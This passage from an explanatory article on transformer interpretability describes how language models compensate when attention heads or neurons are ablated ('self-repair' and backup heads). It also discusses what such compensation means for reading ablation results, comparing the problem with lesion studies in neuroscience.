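Here S/S′ is 1.05, which gives 0.05 × 11.1 − 1.05 × 1.1 = −0.6. Because the old score is large, a small change in the divisor can hide much of a head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same compensation in ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time from models of several families. Compensation was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after a useful head was removed. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalization alone made up for roughly 30% of its contribution, a figure they treat as a rough guide.

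Some of the compensation also came from small sets of neurons. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the helpful neurons changed with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most compensation.

### Does anything switch on?

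The usual name for this effect, "self-repair", suggests that the network detects a fault and responds to it. Later parts may instead always respond to the signal in proportion to its strength, and removing an earlier part only reveals this. A single removal can't distinguish these explanations. In the example, the backup head contributes 0 when the first head is intact and 0.5 when it is gone. If the first head's output were cut by half, a backup that responds in proportion would contribute about 0.25, while one that switches on only after a complete loss would still contribute 0.

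In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test on four open models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to several values between their activations on a true statement and a matching false one, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

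The signal could reach 81 later neurons and directions, of which 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. A line fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at two settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Most of the 68 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The parts whose input weights were most closely aligned with the first neurons' output vectors also tended to respond most strongly, so the weights partly predict which parts will compensate.

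Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensating parts are counterweights, which push against the signal in the intact model and stop when the signal disappears. This closely resembles Makin and Krakauer's explanation of remapping, in which injury reveals a capacity that was already there. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and one position in the prompt, and chose parts connected with words for truth and falsehood. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. The type of intervention may explain the difference, since setting a neuron to its value on a matching statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

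Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written, even when nothing has been removed. The cancellation grew when they strengthened the earlier layer's output and shrank when they weakened it. But it can't explain all compensation, because it was absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers first described backup heads.

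### Hidden backups

Those backup heads were found with a simple test. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the smallest version of GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

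Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally make names less likely in the model's output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two such heads. Other compensating heads had little negative effect in the intact model and helped only after the removal.

These results make both negative and positive findings from ablation harder to interpret. A part whose removal changes little may be unimportant, or another part may have compensated for its loss. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can, in principle, look irrelevant in an otherwise intact model, even to a researcher who measures its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone.

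The same difficulty affects tests of reuse. If a head helps with both translation and arithmetic but has a backup only for translation, ablating it will make it look like an arithmetic head. So researchers can't directly infer a part's functions from what a transformer loses without it, just as neuroscientists can't from a patient's deficits after brain damage. This is true of the transformer even though none of its connections have changed.

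### Repeating and reversing a lesion

A researcher who suspects that a transformer has a backup for a removed part can restore that part and try something else. This isn't possible in studies of stroke patients. Cooling a cat's cortex is also reversible, but the experimenter can't hold the rest of the brain in the state it was in before the cooling.

In a transformer, researchers can routinely test for compensation by fixing other components at the outputs they had in the intact model. Gong and colleagues removed the three name-copying heads and fixed the suspected backup heads in this way. The model's preference for "Mary" then fell sharply, which confirmed that the backup heads had been compensating.

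Repeating removal experiments isn't enough to find backups, because there are too many combinations to try. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and roughly 10¹⁶ sets of eleven. Gong and colleagues removed the three known heads and measured how much more each remaining head then mattered. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method works when researchers already know which part to remove first.
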